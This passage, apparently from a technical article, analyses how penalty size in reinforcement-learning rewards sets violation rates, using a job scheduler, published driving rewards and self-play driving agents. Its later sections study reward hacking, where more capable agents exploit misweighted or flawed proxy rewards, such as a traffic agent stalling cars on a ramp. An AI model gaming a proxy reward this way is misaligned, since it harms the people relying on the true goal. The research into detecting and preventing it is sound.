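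In the example, each state is a type of job, so each step in the table changes how the scheduler treats one type. In a real scheduler, a state might combine the type of job, the hour and how clean the Californian grid is. Changing the policy in one state can alter the share of late jobs a great deal if that state is common, but very little if it is rare.

### Penalties that are smaller than they look

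The break-even condition uses the penalty as it enters the reward sum, after any scaling. Suppose a designer sets the penalty at 6, enough to keep all three types of job on time, but the software divides the number of late jobs by a normalisation factor of 10. The effective penalty is then 0.6, and two-thirds of the jobs run late. Dividing the entire reward by 10 would not change the best policy, because the savings from running late would shrink in the same proportion as the penalty, although any bonus for randomness would then count for more relative to the reward.

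Averaging the penalty over jobs has a similar effect. Some rewards penalise the share of jobs that finished late in a step but add up the electricity and carbon of all the jobs. With a penalty of 6 and 20 jobs finishing in the step, each late job lowers the reward by 6 / 20 = 0.3 points, so the agent earns more reward by running every type late. With two jobs in the step, each late job lowers the reward by 3 points, and only the 5.0 type is worth running late. A missed deadline therefore lowers the reward less when the cluster is busier. Averaging the savings over the same jobs would remove the problem.

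Discounting also shrinks a delayed penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 15-minute step, a penalty that arrives a day after the decision to wait keeps 0.99⁹⁶, or about 38%, of its value. If the saving of 1.8 points arrives immediately, the penalty must be at least 1.8 / 0.38, or about 4.7, to offset it.

| Delay before the penalty | Share of its value that remains | Break-even penalty for a saving of 1.8 |
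|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.8 |
| 4 hours | 85% | 2.1 |
| 12 hours | 62% | 2.9 |
| 1 day | 38% | 4.7 |
| 2 days | 15% | 12.4 |
| 1 week | 0.1% | about 1,540 |

For the 5.0 type, a one-day delay raises the break-even penalty to 13.1. A penalty of 6 would prevent all late jobs if the agent incurred it at once, but with a day's delay it leaves a third of them late.

Even these figures can be too low, because waiting also postpones the electricity bill. Suppose that running a job now costs 4.0 points in electricity and carbon, while running it tomorrow costs 2.2 points but makes it late. Discounting reduces tomorrow's 2.2 points to 0.84. For the agent, the saving is therefore 3.16 points instead of 1.8, and the break-even penalty is about 8.3.

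In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues derive the general form of this effect for systems that must never fail, such as a robot that must not fall. They prove that a finite penalty can make every optimal controller avoid failure whenever possible, provided that failure, once unavoidable, happens within some maximum time T. The penalty that guarantees this grows in proportion to 1/γᵀ, so it can be very large when the agent's horizon is short compared with the time failure takes to happen.

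Two remedies follow from the formula. One is to use a discount factor closer to 1. At 0.999 per step, a penalty a day away keeps 91% of its value, and the break-even penalty for a saving of 1.8 is about 2. The other is to apply the penalty earlier. If a job's running time is known, the simulator can subtract the penalty as soon as there is too little time left to finish the job before its deadline.

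*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) cancels the discount by dividing a penalty at step t by γᵗ, so every violation counts equally when seen from the start of the run. This suits short tasks, but in a 30-day simulation of 2,880 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, it would multiply a penalty at the last step by nearly four trillion.

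### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

So far we have set the penalty first and then worked out the share of late jobs. An operator usually starts with a limit, such as "at most 20% of jobs late", and wants the largest saving within it. This is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a task in which an agent maximises one quantity while keeping others within stated limits.

In the three-job example, the solution is to use the whole allowance on the 5.0 type, which saves the most per late job. That type makes up a third of all jobs, so running 60% of its jobs late makes 20% of all jobs late and saves an average of 1.0 point per job.

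The standard mathematical treatment replaces the limit with a price. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it in the usual form, which for the scheduler becomes

saving − λ × (share of jobs late − limit)

This expression is the *Lagrangian*, and λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For a fixed λ, the term λ × limit is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is equivalent to training an agent with a penalty of λ per late job. The right multiplier is the one at which the constrained solution is also among the best solutions of the penalised problem.

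With a limit of 20%, that multiplier is 5.0, which is the slope of the hexagon's upper edge at that limit. It measures how much loosening the limit would save, so relaxing it from 20% to 21% would save another 0.05 points per job. The multiplier is 1.8 for a limit between 33% and 67%, and 0.4 for a limit between 67% and 100%. In each case, it is the break-even penalty of the next job the operator would let run late if the limit were slightly looser.

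*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that no policy can beat the constrained solution by more than the multiplier times the policy's excess over the limit. A scheduler that runs all the 5.0 jobs late exceeds the 20% limit by 13.3 percentage points and saves 0.67 points more per job than the constrained solution, which is exactly the maximum, 5.0 × 0.133. A scheduler that runs every job late exceeds the limit by 80 percentage points and saves 1.4 points more per job, well under the maximum of 4.0.

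The same proof gives an upper bound on the multiplier without solving the problem. For any policy that stays strictly below the limit, the multiplier is at most the saving that policy gives up, compared with the best policy that respects the limit, divided by its unused allowance. Finishing everything on time gives up 1.0 point of saving and leaves the whole 20% unused, so the multiplier is at most 1.0 / 0.2 = 5.0. In practice nobody knows the best constrained saving in advance, but the best saving with no limit is at least as large, so it can be used instead. Here it is 2.4, which gives a looser bound of 2.4 / 0.2 = 12. A perfectly trained agent with any penalty above 12 would be certain to respect the limit.

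Jiang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for agents that keep track of their accumulated violations. The penalty they show to be sufficient is the extra reward an agent could gain by ignoring the limit rather than never exceeding it in any run, divided by a measure of slack. Penalties set this way guarantee compliance, but the resulting policy may be far from the best. With a penalty of 12, the three-job scheduler would run no jobs late and give up the 1.0 point per job that the operator was willing to accept late jobs to gain.

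### Penalising only the excess

The optimisation literature has a penalty that avoids this waste. It leaves violations within the limit free and charges only for the excess:

saving − κ × max(0, share of jobs late − limit)

With a limit of 20% and κ = 6, the scheduler earns 1.0 point per job when 20% of jobs are late. At 33% it earns 1.67 − 6 × 0.133 = 0.87, and with no late jobs it earns nothing, so 20% is the best choice. The same is true at κ = 60 and κ = 600. At κ = 4, which is below the multiplier, a late share of 33% earns 1.13 points, more than the 1.0 earned at 20%, so the scheduler breaks the limit.

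Such a penalty is *exact*, meaning that a finite value gives precisely the constrained solution. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces the idea to Eremin (1966) and Zangwill (1967), who extended the big-M method from linear programming. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a standard version for convex problems, in which any κ above the multiplier works. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same principle to each update of a learning agent with several constraints, where κ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier. Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, showed that for convex problems a single sufficiently large value is enough, so the problem need not be solved repeatedly with ever larger penalties.

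The sharp corner in the formula is essential. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, contrasts it with the popular quadratic penalty, which is proportional to the square of the excess. Squaring makes the penalty for a small excess tiny, so the best policy always exceeds the limit a little. If the scheduler's penalty is (κ / 2) × excess², the best policy exceeds the limit by 5.0 / κ. It runs 25% of jobs late at κ = 100 and 20.5% at κ = 1,000. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

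Burke's condition for a finite exact penalty to exist is that the problem is "calm", meaning that relaxing the constraint slightly improves the objective at most in proportion to the relaxation. If the gain instead grew with the square root of the excess, it would exceed the penalty when the excess was small enough, whatever finite penalty coefficient was chosen. The three-job scheduler is calm because no edge of its hexagon is vertical.

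But an exact penalty of this kind does not fit into an ordinary reward. The simulator can subtract 6 points when a job finishes late, but whether that job is part of the excess depends on the share of late jobs over the whole month. Luo and Pappas point out that standard methods require the total reward to be a sum over individual steps, and a non-linear function of long-run averages is not such a sum. Some training algorithms therefore estimate the average separately and apply the penalty to that estimate. A designer who can only edit the reward usually has to use a fixed penalty for every violation.

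### What a fixed price cannot do

A fixed penalty alone cannot make the three-job scheduler settle on a late share of 20%. At 4.99 it runs 33% of jobs late, and at 5.01 it runs none late. At exactly 5.0, every share from 0% to 33% earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer 20%. Adding a bonus for randomness can produce a 20% share, but only if the penalty is set very precisely. With α at 0.01, a penalty of 4.996 gives 20%, while 4.986 gives about 27% and 5.006 gives about 12%.

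This difficulty disappears when the limit is zero, because any penalty above 5.0 then produces the best constrained policy, which has no late jobs. The guarantee from Massiani and colleagues also applies when failure must never happen, and they show that it doesn't extend to limits that permit some failures. In their example, the agent can take either a safe action or a rewarding one that leads to failure, and the limit allows the risky action 10% of the time. Taking the risky action 10% of the time is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 10, and at that penalty always failing and never failing are optimal too.

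Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, establish the general result with a patrol problem. An agent moves between a centre and two outer regions. From the centre it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. One solution is to toss a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves, which divides the time equally between the three places.

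Suppose the designer gives 1 point for each step in the centre and chooses fixed rewards for the two regions. If both rewards are below 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent goes there and stays. If both are worth exactly 1, every step earns the same reward and any behaviour is optimal. So no choice of fixed rewards makes the policies that solve the problem the only optimal ones.

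The hexagon illustrates the reason. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic best policy. The solution to a constrained problem, however, often has to mix actions. A mixture can be optimal for a single reward only if the actions it mixes are equally good, and then the deterministic policies that choose among them are optimal too. The right multiplier still gives the correct value for the best achievable objective, but it doesn't identify a policy that achieves it.

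An agent with a memory can mix policies without randomness. A scheduler that counts could run three out of every five of the 5.0 jobs late, and a patrol could follow a fixed route with two steps in each region between visits to the centre. But the agent needs the count in its state, and a reward with a fixed penalty gives it no reason to use the count. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the multipliers rise and fall while the agent is operating, so it alternates between policies and meets the limits on average.

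The problem is worse when mixing is impossible, as with a model whose designer must choose one set of parameters. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for angles between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. If the designer adds a penalty of c × sin x instead, every c below 1 leads to 90 degrees, where the sine is twice the limit, and every c above 1 leads to 0 degrees, where the constraint holds but the cosine is at its highest. At c = 1 those two extremes tie, and 30 degrees is still worse than either.

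How much this matters for a real scheduler depends on its workload. If the savings vary smoothly from job to job, a fixed penalty that a fifth of the jobs' savings exceed will give a late share very close to 20%. The practical problem is finding that penalty. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find the coefficient that would leave a neural network with half its parameters. They searched by repeatedly halving the interval between a value that was too low and one that was too high.

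The threshold may also differ between tasks. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while keeping the average torque on their motors below 25% of a reference level. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.1, a four-legged robot called Ant stayed within the limit, at 16.6%, and kept about three-quarters of the reward it earned with no penalty. Humanoid exceeded the limit with the same coefficient, at 28.5%. HalfCheetah stayed within it, at 13.9%, but its reward fell from 2,990 to about zero. With a coefficient of 0.00001, all six robots exceeded the limit.

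Even a well-tuned penalty controls only the average number of violations. Singh and colleagues wanted their Craftax agents to commit at most one violation per episode (one complete play of the game). A fixed penalty can't express this limit, because two violations in one episode reduce the total reward by the same amount as one violation in each of two episodes. They compared agents with similar average game reward. In the worst tenth of each agent's episodes, agents trained with fixed penalties averaged 2.20 violations, while agents whose reward largely stopped counting once an episode went over the limit averaged 1.04.

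## How cheap were crashes in published driving rewards?

Designers who train a simulated car usually give it points for progress and take points away for a collision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) audited these penalties across published research, apparently for the first time. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner later looked for ways to validate driving rewards in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and found only the manual checks from this audit. Most of the rewards they reviewed were still plain sums of separate terms, and they describe hand-set collision penalties as hard to interpret.

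Knox and colleagues gathered 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so they asked the other nine research teams for the missing details. They could score nine of the ten rewards. In the tenth paper's simulator, a collision appears to be impossible.

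### A crash or a parked car

The simplest check compares the scores of two cars. One drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the car that crashes a higher score.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
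| Town driving from camera images (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Car-racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving with traffic lights (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersection with a clear view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
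| Crowd of pedestrians (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

These scores are undiscounted sums. Where a paper didn't give the route length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed one kilometre. For the crowd, they print a crash score of −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The table instead gives the score that their later figures imply.

The rewards fail for different reasons. The racing game's reward has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues don't hold the game to real-world safety standards. The 2017 CARLA reward gives one point per metre of progress and, as they read it, deducts 0.00002 points for the worst possible damage, the same as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The reward with the motion planner deducts 50 points for a collision, but a car that stays parked for the six minutes allowed loses 3,711 points, mostly for driving below its target speed.

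In the roundabout task, the car loses one point for every second that passes and 10 points for a collision, which also ends the drive. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road for more than ten seconds, the car loses fewer points by hitting it at once than by waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues use a similar situation to show how penalties for slow progress can outweigh a collision penalty.

All nine rewards give their highest score to a safe arrival. In most of them, a crash halfway scores about half as much, because the trip ends and the agent gets no points for the remaining distance. An agent that can drive safely therefore scores higher by doing so, even where the collision penalty is negligible. Problems arise when the agent can't drive safely, or when the only safe option is to stay put.

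### From a score to kilometres per collision

Two rewards pass this check, but a reward that ranks staying parked above a drive that is sure to end in a crash can still favor driving when crashes are frequent. To measure how frequent, Knox and colleagues calculate an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. This is the same break-even condition, solved for the violation rate with the penalty fixed.

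The calculation starts from the three scores in the table. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the indifference point is where

p × (score for arriving) + (1 − p) × (score for crashing) = score for staying parked

At that point the car completes p / (1 − p) safe trips for every crash. Each safe trip covers the whole route and the crash covers half of it, so

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

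The intersection reward gives the clearest example. Its designers used it for crossings with clear and with blocked views, and Knox and colleagues score the clear one, which has a time limit of 20 seconds. The reward deducts 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. The scores follow from a few assumptions about timing:

- A car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 point.
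- A car that crosses in four seconds loses 0.2 points for time and gains 1, for a total of 0.8.
- A car that crashes after two seconds loses 0.1 points for time and 10 for the collision, for a total of −10.1.

Driving scores as well as never moving when the probability of a safe crossing is p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash. The route is about 20 metres long, so this indifference point allows one crash every 0.11 kilometres. Applying the designers' training discount factor of 0.99 at every step raises the figure only to about 0.14 kilometres.

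American drivers aged 16 and 17 have about one police-reported crash per 112,000 kilometres, or one per 5.6 million crossings of this length. By the same formula, the collision penalty would have to be about 10 million points, instead of 10, for driving at that crash rate to score no better than waiting.

### The comparison with drunk teenagers

The most risk-averse of the nine rewards is the one for driving through a crowd. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. The average speed in that task is about 1.35 metres per second, which gives a penalty of roughly 2,300 points. The indifference point is 25 safe trips per crash, but each trip is only 40 metres long, so this equals one collision per 1.02 kilometres.

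Knox and colleagues compare this with an estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. They calculate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score as well under this reward as a parked car. Under each of the nine rewards, a car could crash at least as often as those drivers and still match a parked car's score.

The human figures are rough. The crash rates come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which lists 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles for drivers aged 16 and 17, and 315 for those aged 50 to 59. Knox and colleagues multiply the teenage rate by 37, a separate estimate of how much driving over the legal alcohol limit raises crash risk. The result is about one crash per 3,000 kilometres, which makes the ratio closer to 3,000 than 2,000.

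They describe the human figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts, since the law forbids drunk driving but lets 16-year-olds drive. The comparison also makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are. Many minor bumps are missing from police reports, and a turn across an intersection or a drive through a crowd is riskier per metre than an average stretch of road. Corrections for these differences would have to be enormous to close a gap of three orders of magnitude.

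### Would a stricter penalty stop the car from learning?

Lenient penalties can be practical because a beginner crashes constantly. If each crash carries a large penalty, the agent may correctly learn that it isn't good enough to drive, then stay put and never get the experience it needs to improve. With a penalty of 10 million points at the intersection, an agent would score higher by waiting unless it could make more than five million crossings per crash.

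In practice, penalizing collisions can make a driving agent freeze. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that an agent acting at random hits other cars and road edges far more often than it reaches its goal. If each hit is penalized, the agent can come to expect a bad outcome from any movement and stop moving. They recommend enough random exploration early in training for the agent to experience successes as well. They also discuss removing a car when it collides, without a penalty, so that it loses only the chance of reaching its goal.

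Knox and colleagues accept the difficulty but reply that a penalty that is lenient enough for a beginner is too lenient for a better driver. The intersection reward shows how quickly the appropriate value changes:

| Agent's crash rate | Penalty at which driving and waiting score the same |
|---|---|
| 1 crossing in 10 | 17 |
| 1 crossing in 100 | 179 |
| 1 crossing in 1,000 | 1,799 |

The effective weight on collisions has to rise as the agent improves. Knox and colleagues suggest defining the true reward with a risk tolerance suitable for real roads, then starting training with a smaller collision weight and gradually raising it to the true value. A designer could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Knox and colleagues leave it to later research to show that agents can learn to drive from rewards that pass their checks.

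All eight research teams in the audit that explained their design process had adjusted the reward weights by trial and error until they were satisfied with the agent's behaviour. This can hide a penalty that is too small, because a weight that produces acceptable driving after a short training run may not do so after a longer one or with another learning algorithm.

### A cheap collision that stays rare

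In the 2025 experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, agents rarely crash even though the penalty for a collision (0.75) is smaller than the reward for reaching the goal (1.0). Leaving the road also carries a penalty of 0.75. The simulator recreates nine-second traffic scenes from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo. A single policy controls up to 64 cars in each scene and learns by driving among copies of itself, which is called *self-play*.

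A car can keep driving after a collision. If it hits another vehicle once and then reaches its goal, its total reward is 0.25, which is more than the zero it would get by staying parked. A second collision would lower the total to −0.5.

In 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on, an average of 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Some of these cars started almost at their goals. Without them, 0.5% of cars collided and 0.6% left the road.

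The low collision rate makes sense when the alternative to colliding is arriving safely instead of staying parked. A car that reaches its goal without hitting anyone earns 1.0, four times as much as one that collides on the way. To avoid a collision, it usually only has to slow down or steer around another vehicle. The discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, so arriving one second later reduces the goal's value by about 10%. Even a nine-second delay would reduce it by about 0.6, which is less than the 0.75 lost in a collision.

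Colliding therefore gives the car a higher return only when avoiding the collision means missing the goal. Even then, the car has to reach its goal within about three seconds of the impact, or discounting shrinks the goal's value below the penalty. Such situations are uncommon, but they may explain some of the remaining crashes. Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time, and had higher collision and off-road rates. Other failures look more like limited skill, since they occurred at roundabouts, in tight corners and in crowded scenes that demand careful coordination.

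Scheduling differs from driving because waiting for cheaper or cleaner electricity can reduce the cost or emissions of almost any job. A collision usually doesn't benefit a driver, so a modest penalty is enough to discourage it in most scenes.

Driving is still dangerous when only a small share of scenes end in a collision. If 0.5% of nine-second drives do, a car crashes about once every 30 minutes, the rate Cornelisse and colleagues also report. At an average of 30 kilometres per hour, that would be once every 15 kilometres. By comparison, they cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco.

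### What happens when the penalty varies

Seeing how much a penalty matters requires testing more than one value. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car its own randomly chosen penalties. The policy received these values as input, so it could adapt to them. Each waypoint along the route earned 0.25 points. A collision subtracted C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a car with a coefficient of 0.1 lost only 0.2 points in a collision, less than it earned at one waypoint.

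Cars with very low coefficients did crash more. Pairs in which both cars had a coefficient below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had such a coefficient, although random assignment would put at least one in only about 19% of pairs. When one car had a low coefficient, the other car's coefficient made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, so a careful driver has limited ability to prevent a crash with a careless one.

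Cars with very low penalty coefficients hit the edge of the road more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 did not reduce the rate further. Sisask and colleagues suspect that hitting the edge has so little benefit that a small penalty already outweighs it. The rate should level off like this once a penalty has passed the break-even point in nearly every situation.

Beyond that point, the remaining failures have other causes. When the researchers set every penalty to its maximum and tested the cars on Waymo scenes, the cars still crashed and left the road. In a review of 56 failures, 20% involved another vehicle appearing in front of or inside the car, and in 18% the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it.

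### Collisions with unfamiliar drivers

The low collision rates in self-play also depend on who else is on the road. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained cars with a simple reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a collision penalty of 0.5 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. A collision also removed the car from the scene. They then tested one car at a time among different kinds of traffic, in 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficulty. The car caused a collision in

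- 0.5% of scenes among copies of itself
- 4.0% among cars that followed a simple set of rules
- 21.2% among replays of recorded human drivers

The last test is unusually hard because the replayed drivers can't react to the car. But the car's reward was the same in all three tests, so the penalty can't explain the differences. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with a larger base penalty of 3.0, and the gap between familiar and rule-based traffic was even wider. That policy's reward also had extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping, so the two penalties can't be compared cleanly.

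Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, reduced collisions without changing the penalty. Their reward gave 1 point for reaching the goal and deducted 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Cars trained only by self-play caused collisions with replayed human drivers in 2.1% of scenes. The researchers then trained new cars with an additional term that kept their driving close to a model of human behaviour, built from 30 minutes of recorded driving. These cars caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes.

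## Do more capable agents exploit a small penalty more?

A penalty that is too small does no harm until an agent learns to exploit it, so more capable agents might cause more harm. Pan and colleagues tested this idea in 2022. Their experiment is now dated because it used small neural networks, each trained from scratch on one task, but most later work on the question builds on it. Its results are much weaker for rewards with the wrong weights than they are overall.

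### Nine flawed rewards

The researchers used four simulators, in which an agent drove some of the cars in a stream of traffic, set lockdown rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played an Atari video game. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known flaws, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agent could adjust its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings.

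More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability, a shift Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway, but larger ones learned to stop a car on the ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast and left the cars behind it stuck.

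That reward measured the wrong quantity. Only four of the nine had the right terms with the wrong weights:

| Simulator | Term with too little weight | Marked as misaligned | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost | No | No |
| Atari game | Movement | No | No |

The Atari row of the summary table conflicts with another result in the same paper. The true reward in that game combined points with smooth movement, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. During training, the true reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept improving. That looks like misalignment, but the table marks none. This is probably because the table records the effect of larger networks, while the decline came from longer training. If so, greater capability did harm in two of the four misweighted cases, but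 the harm came from larger networks in only one of them.

### What a better agent finds

When the only flaw in a reward is a penalty that is too small, the two rewards differ by a simple amount:

true reward = proxy reward − (true penalty − proxy penalty) × violations

When an agent improves, its true reward therefore changes by the gain in proxy reward minus the missing part of the penalty multiplied by the number of additional violations. True reward falls only if the subtracted amount is larger than the gain.

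Take the scheduler with three equally common types of job, for which finishing late saves 0.4, 1.8 and 5.0 points. Suppose the operator considers a late job as bad as losing 6 points, but the reward deducts only 1. Four possible agents would score as follows, in points per job:

| Agent | Share of jobs late | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs half of all jobs late at random | 50% | 0.70 | −1.80 |
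| Runs every job on time | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs only the 5.0 type late | 33% | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Runs the 5.0 and 1.8 types late | 67% | 1.60 | −1.73 |

An untrained agent behaves roughly like the one in the first row. If it first learns to recognise the jobs with the largest savings, its proxy and true rewards both rise. Once it can also pick out the 1.8 type, its proxy reward rises by another 0.27 points but its true reward falls by 1.40, a rise and then a fall in true reward like that in the Atari game. A network too small to tell the 1.8 type from the 0.4 type might never learn the behaviour in the last row. The drop would then appear when the designer switched to a larger network.

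An operator willing to accept a third of jobs being late might therefore choose a penalty of 1 after testing the weaker agent, then find two-thirds of jobs late after upgrading to the stronger one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) confirmed in computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings.

### When there is nothing to find

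Suppose instead that the scheduler's reward deducted 5.5 points for each late job. This is still less than the 6 points the operator wants, so the reward is misweighted. But no job saves more than 5.0 points by finishing late, so even a stronger agent would find no late finish that increases its reward.

This could be why three of the four misweighted rewards show no harm in the table. The reduced penalty on hard acceleration may still have been large enough to deter it, or hard acceleration may not have shortened commutes by much. The largest networks may also have been too weak to find the violations that would have increased their reward, or violations may have increased while gains elsewhere made up for them even under the true reward. The table marks only whether the true reward fell, so it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

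Greater capability can even reduce violations. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes a small grid world with pits that the agent is supposed to avoid. It varies the reward for falling into a pit and calculates that seeking a pit becomes the best policy once that reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, trained agents headed for the nearest pit in all ten runs, matching the exact solution. At +5, avoiding the pits was still the best policy, but an insufficiently trained agent headed for them because they were a convenient shortcut. Better training would make the agent avoid the pits at +5 and seek them at +20.

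A more capable agent may also find better ways to satisfy the constraint, as the drivers trained by self-play did. A scheduler that forecasts grid conditions well could often find a clean hour before the deadline, which would reduce the saving from running late and lower the break-even penalty.

### The same simulators, with other flaws

Several later papers reuse these simulators, mostly to test ways of preventing harm rather than to compare agents of different sizes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks and added a simple grid world and a language-model task. For each task they built a *base policy*, a reasonable starting behaviour such as an imitation of ordinary human driving. They then trained agents on a flawed proxy, with and without an extra term that kept the agent's behaviour close to the base policy. The table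 gives the median true reward over five runs; values closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy plus best closeness term | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | Political cost is missing | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | Treatment cost replaces health risk | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

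In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues had used the two rewards the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward.

None of these proxies is one of the four misweighted rewards from 2022. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights for the same traffic and epidemic tasks. In traffic, the proxy and the true reward both weight acceleration at 1 and the gap between cars at 0.1. The only difference is that the proxy rewards speed and the true reward favors short commutes, so the twenty-five-fold loss in that task is not evidence about penalties that are too small.

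The epidemic task is closer to the question. Its true reward gives political cost a weight of 10, while the proxy leaves that cost out, in effect giving it a weight of zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that the agent trained on this proxy keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected. The same policy usually stays best over a range of weights, so the agent should behave the same way if the weight is very small but above zero. These experiments don't try weights between 0 and 10, so they don't show how large the weight would have to be before the agent relaxed the lockdowns.

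### Why a good correlation is little comfort

In most of the cases where Pan and colleagues found harm, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues built on this to define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. They argue that designers picture typical behaviour and write a reward that works for it. Optimisation then takes the agent into situations that the base policy rarely or never encounters, where the correlation can stop holding.

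A penalty that is too small passes this test easily. Suppose an existing scheduler finishes 1% of its jobs late, at random. Finishing late saves 2 points, but the penalty is 1 point in the proxy reward and 6 in the true reward. If ordinary differences between jobs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the job-by-job correlation between the two rewards is 0.89. If only one job in a thousand is late, the correlation rises to 0.99. In both cases, the best policy under the proxy finishes every job late, which gains about 1 point of proxy reward per job and loses about 4 points of true reward. A penalty that is too small is therefore harder to detect from the existing scheduler's records when fewer of its jobs are late.

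Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves on the base policy's true reward. To raise that bound, they train the agent to maximise

proxy reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is the correlation. The last quantity, χ², is the chi-squared divergence, which becomes large when the agent often does things that the base policy rarely does. For the scheduler with 1% of jobs late, a policy that ran every job late would have a χ² of 99. The deduction would be about 4.6 points per job, far more than the 1 point to be gained, so the agent would leave the share of late jobs where it was.

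The proof requires the correlation and an agent that avoids anything the base policy never does. It doesn't depend on the kind of flaw, so it also covers misweighted penalties. The protection limited performance in the epidemic task, where the best regularised agent closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

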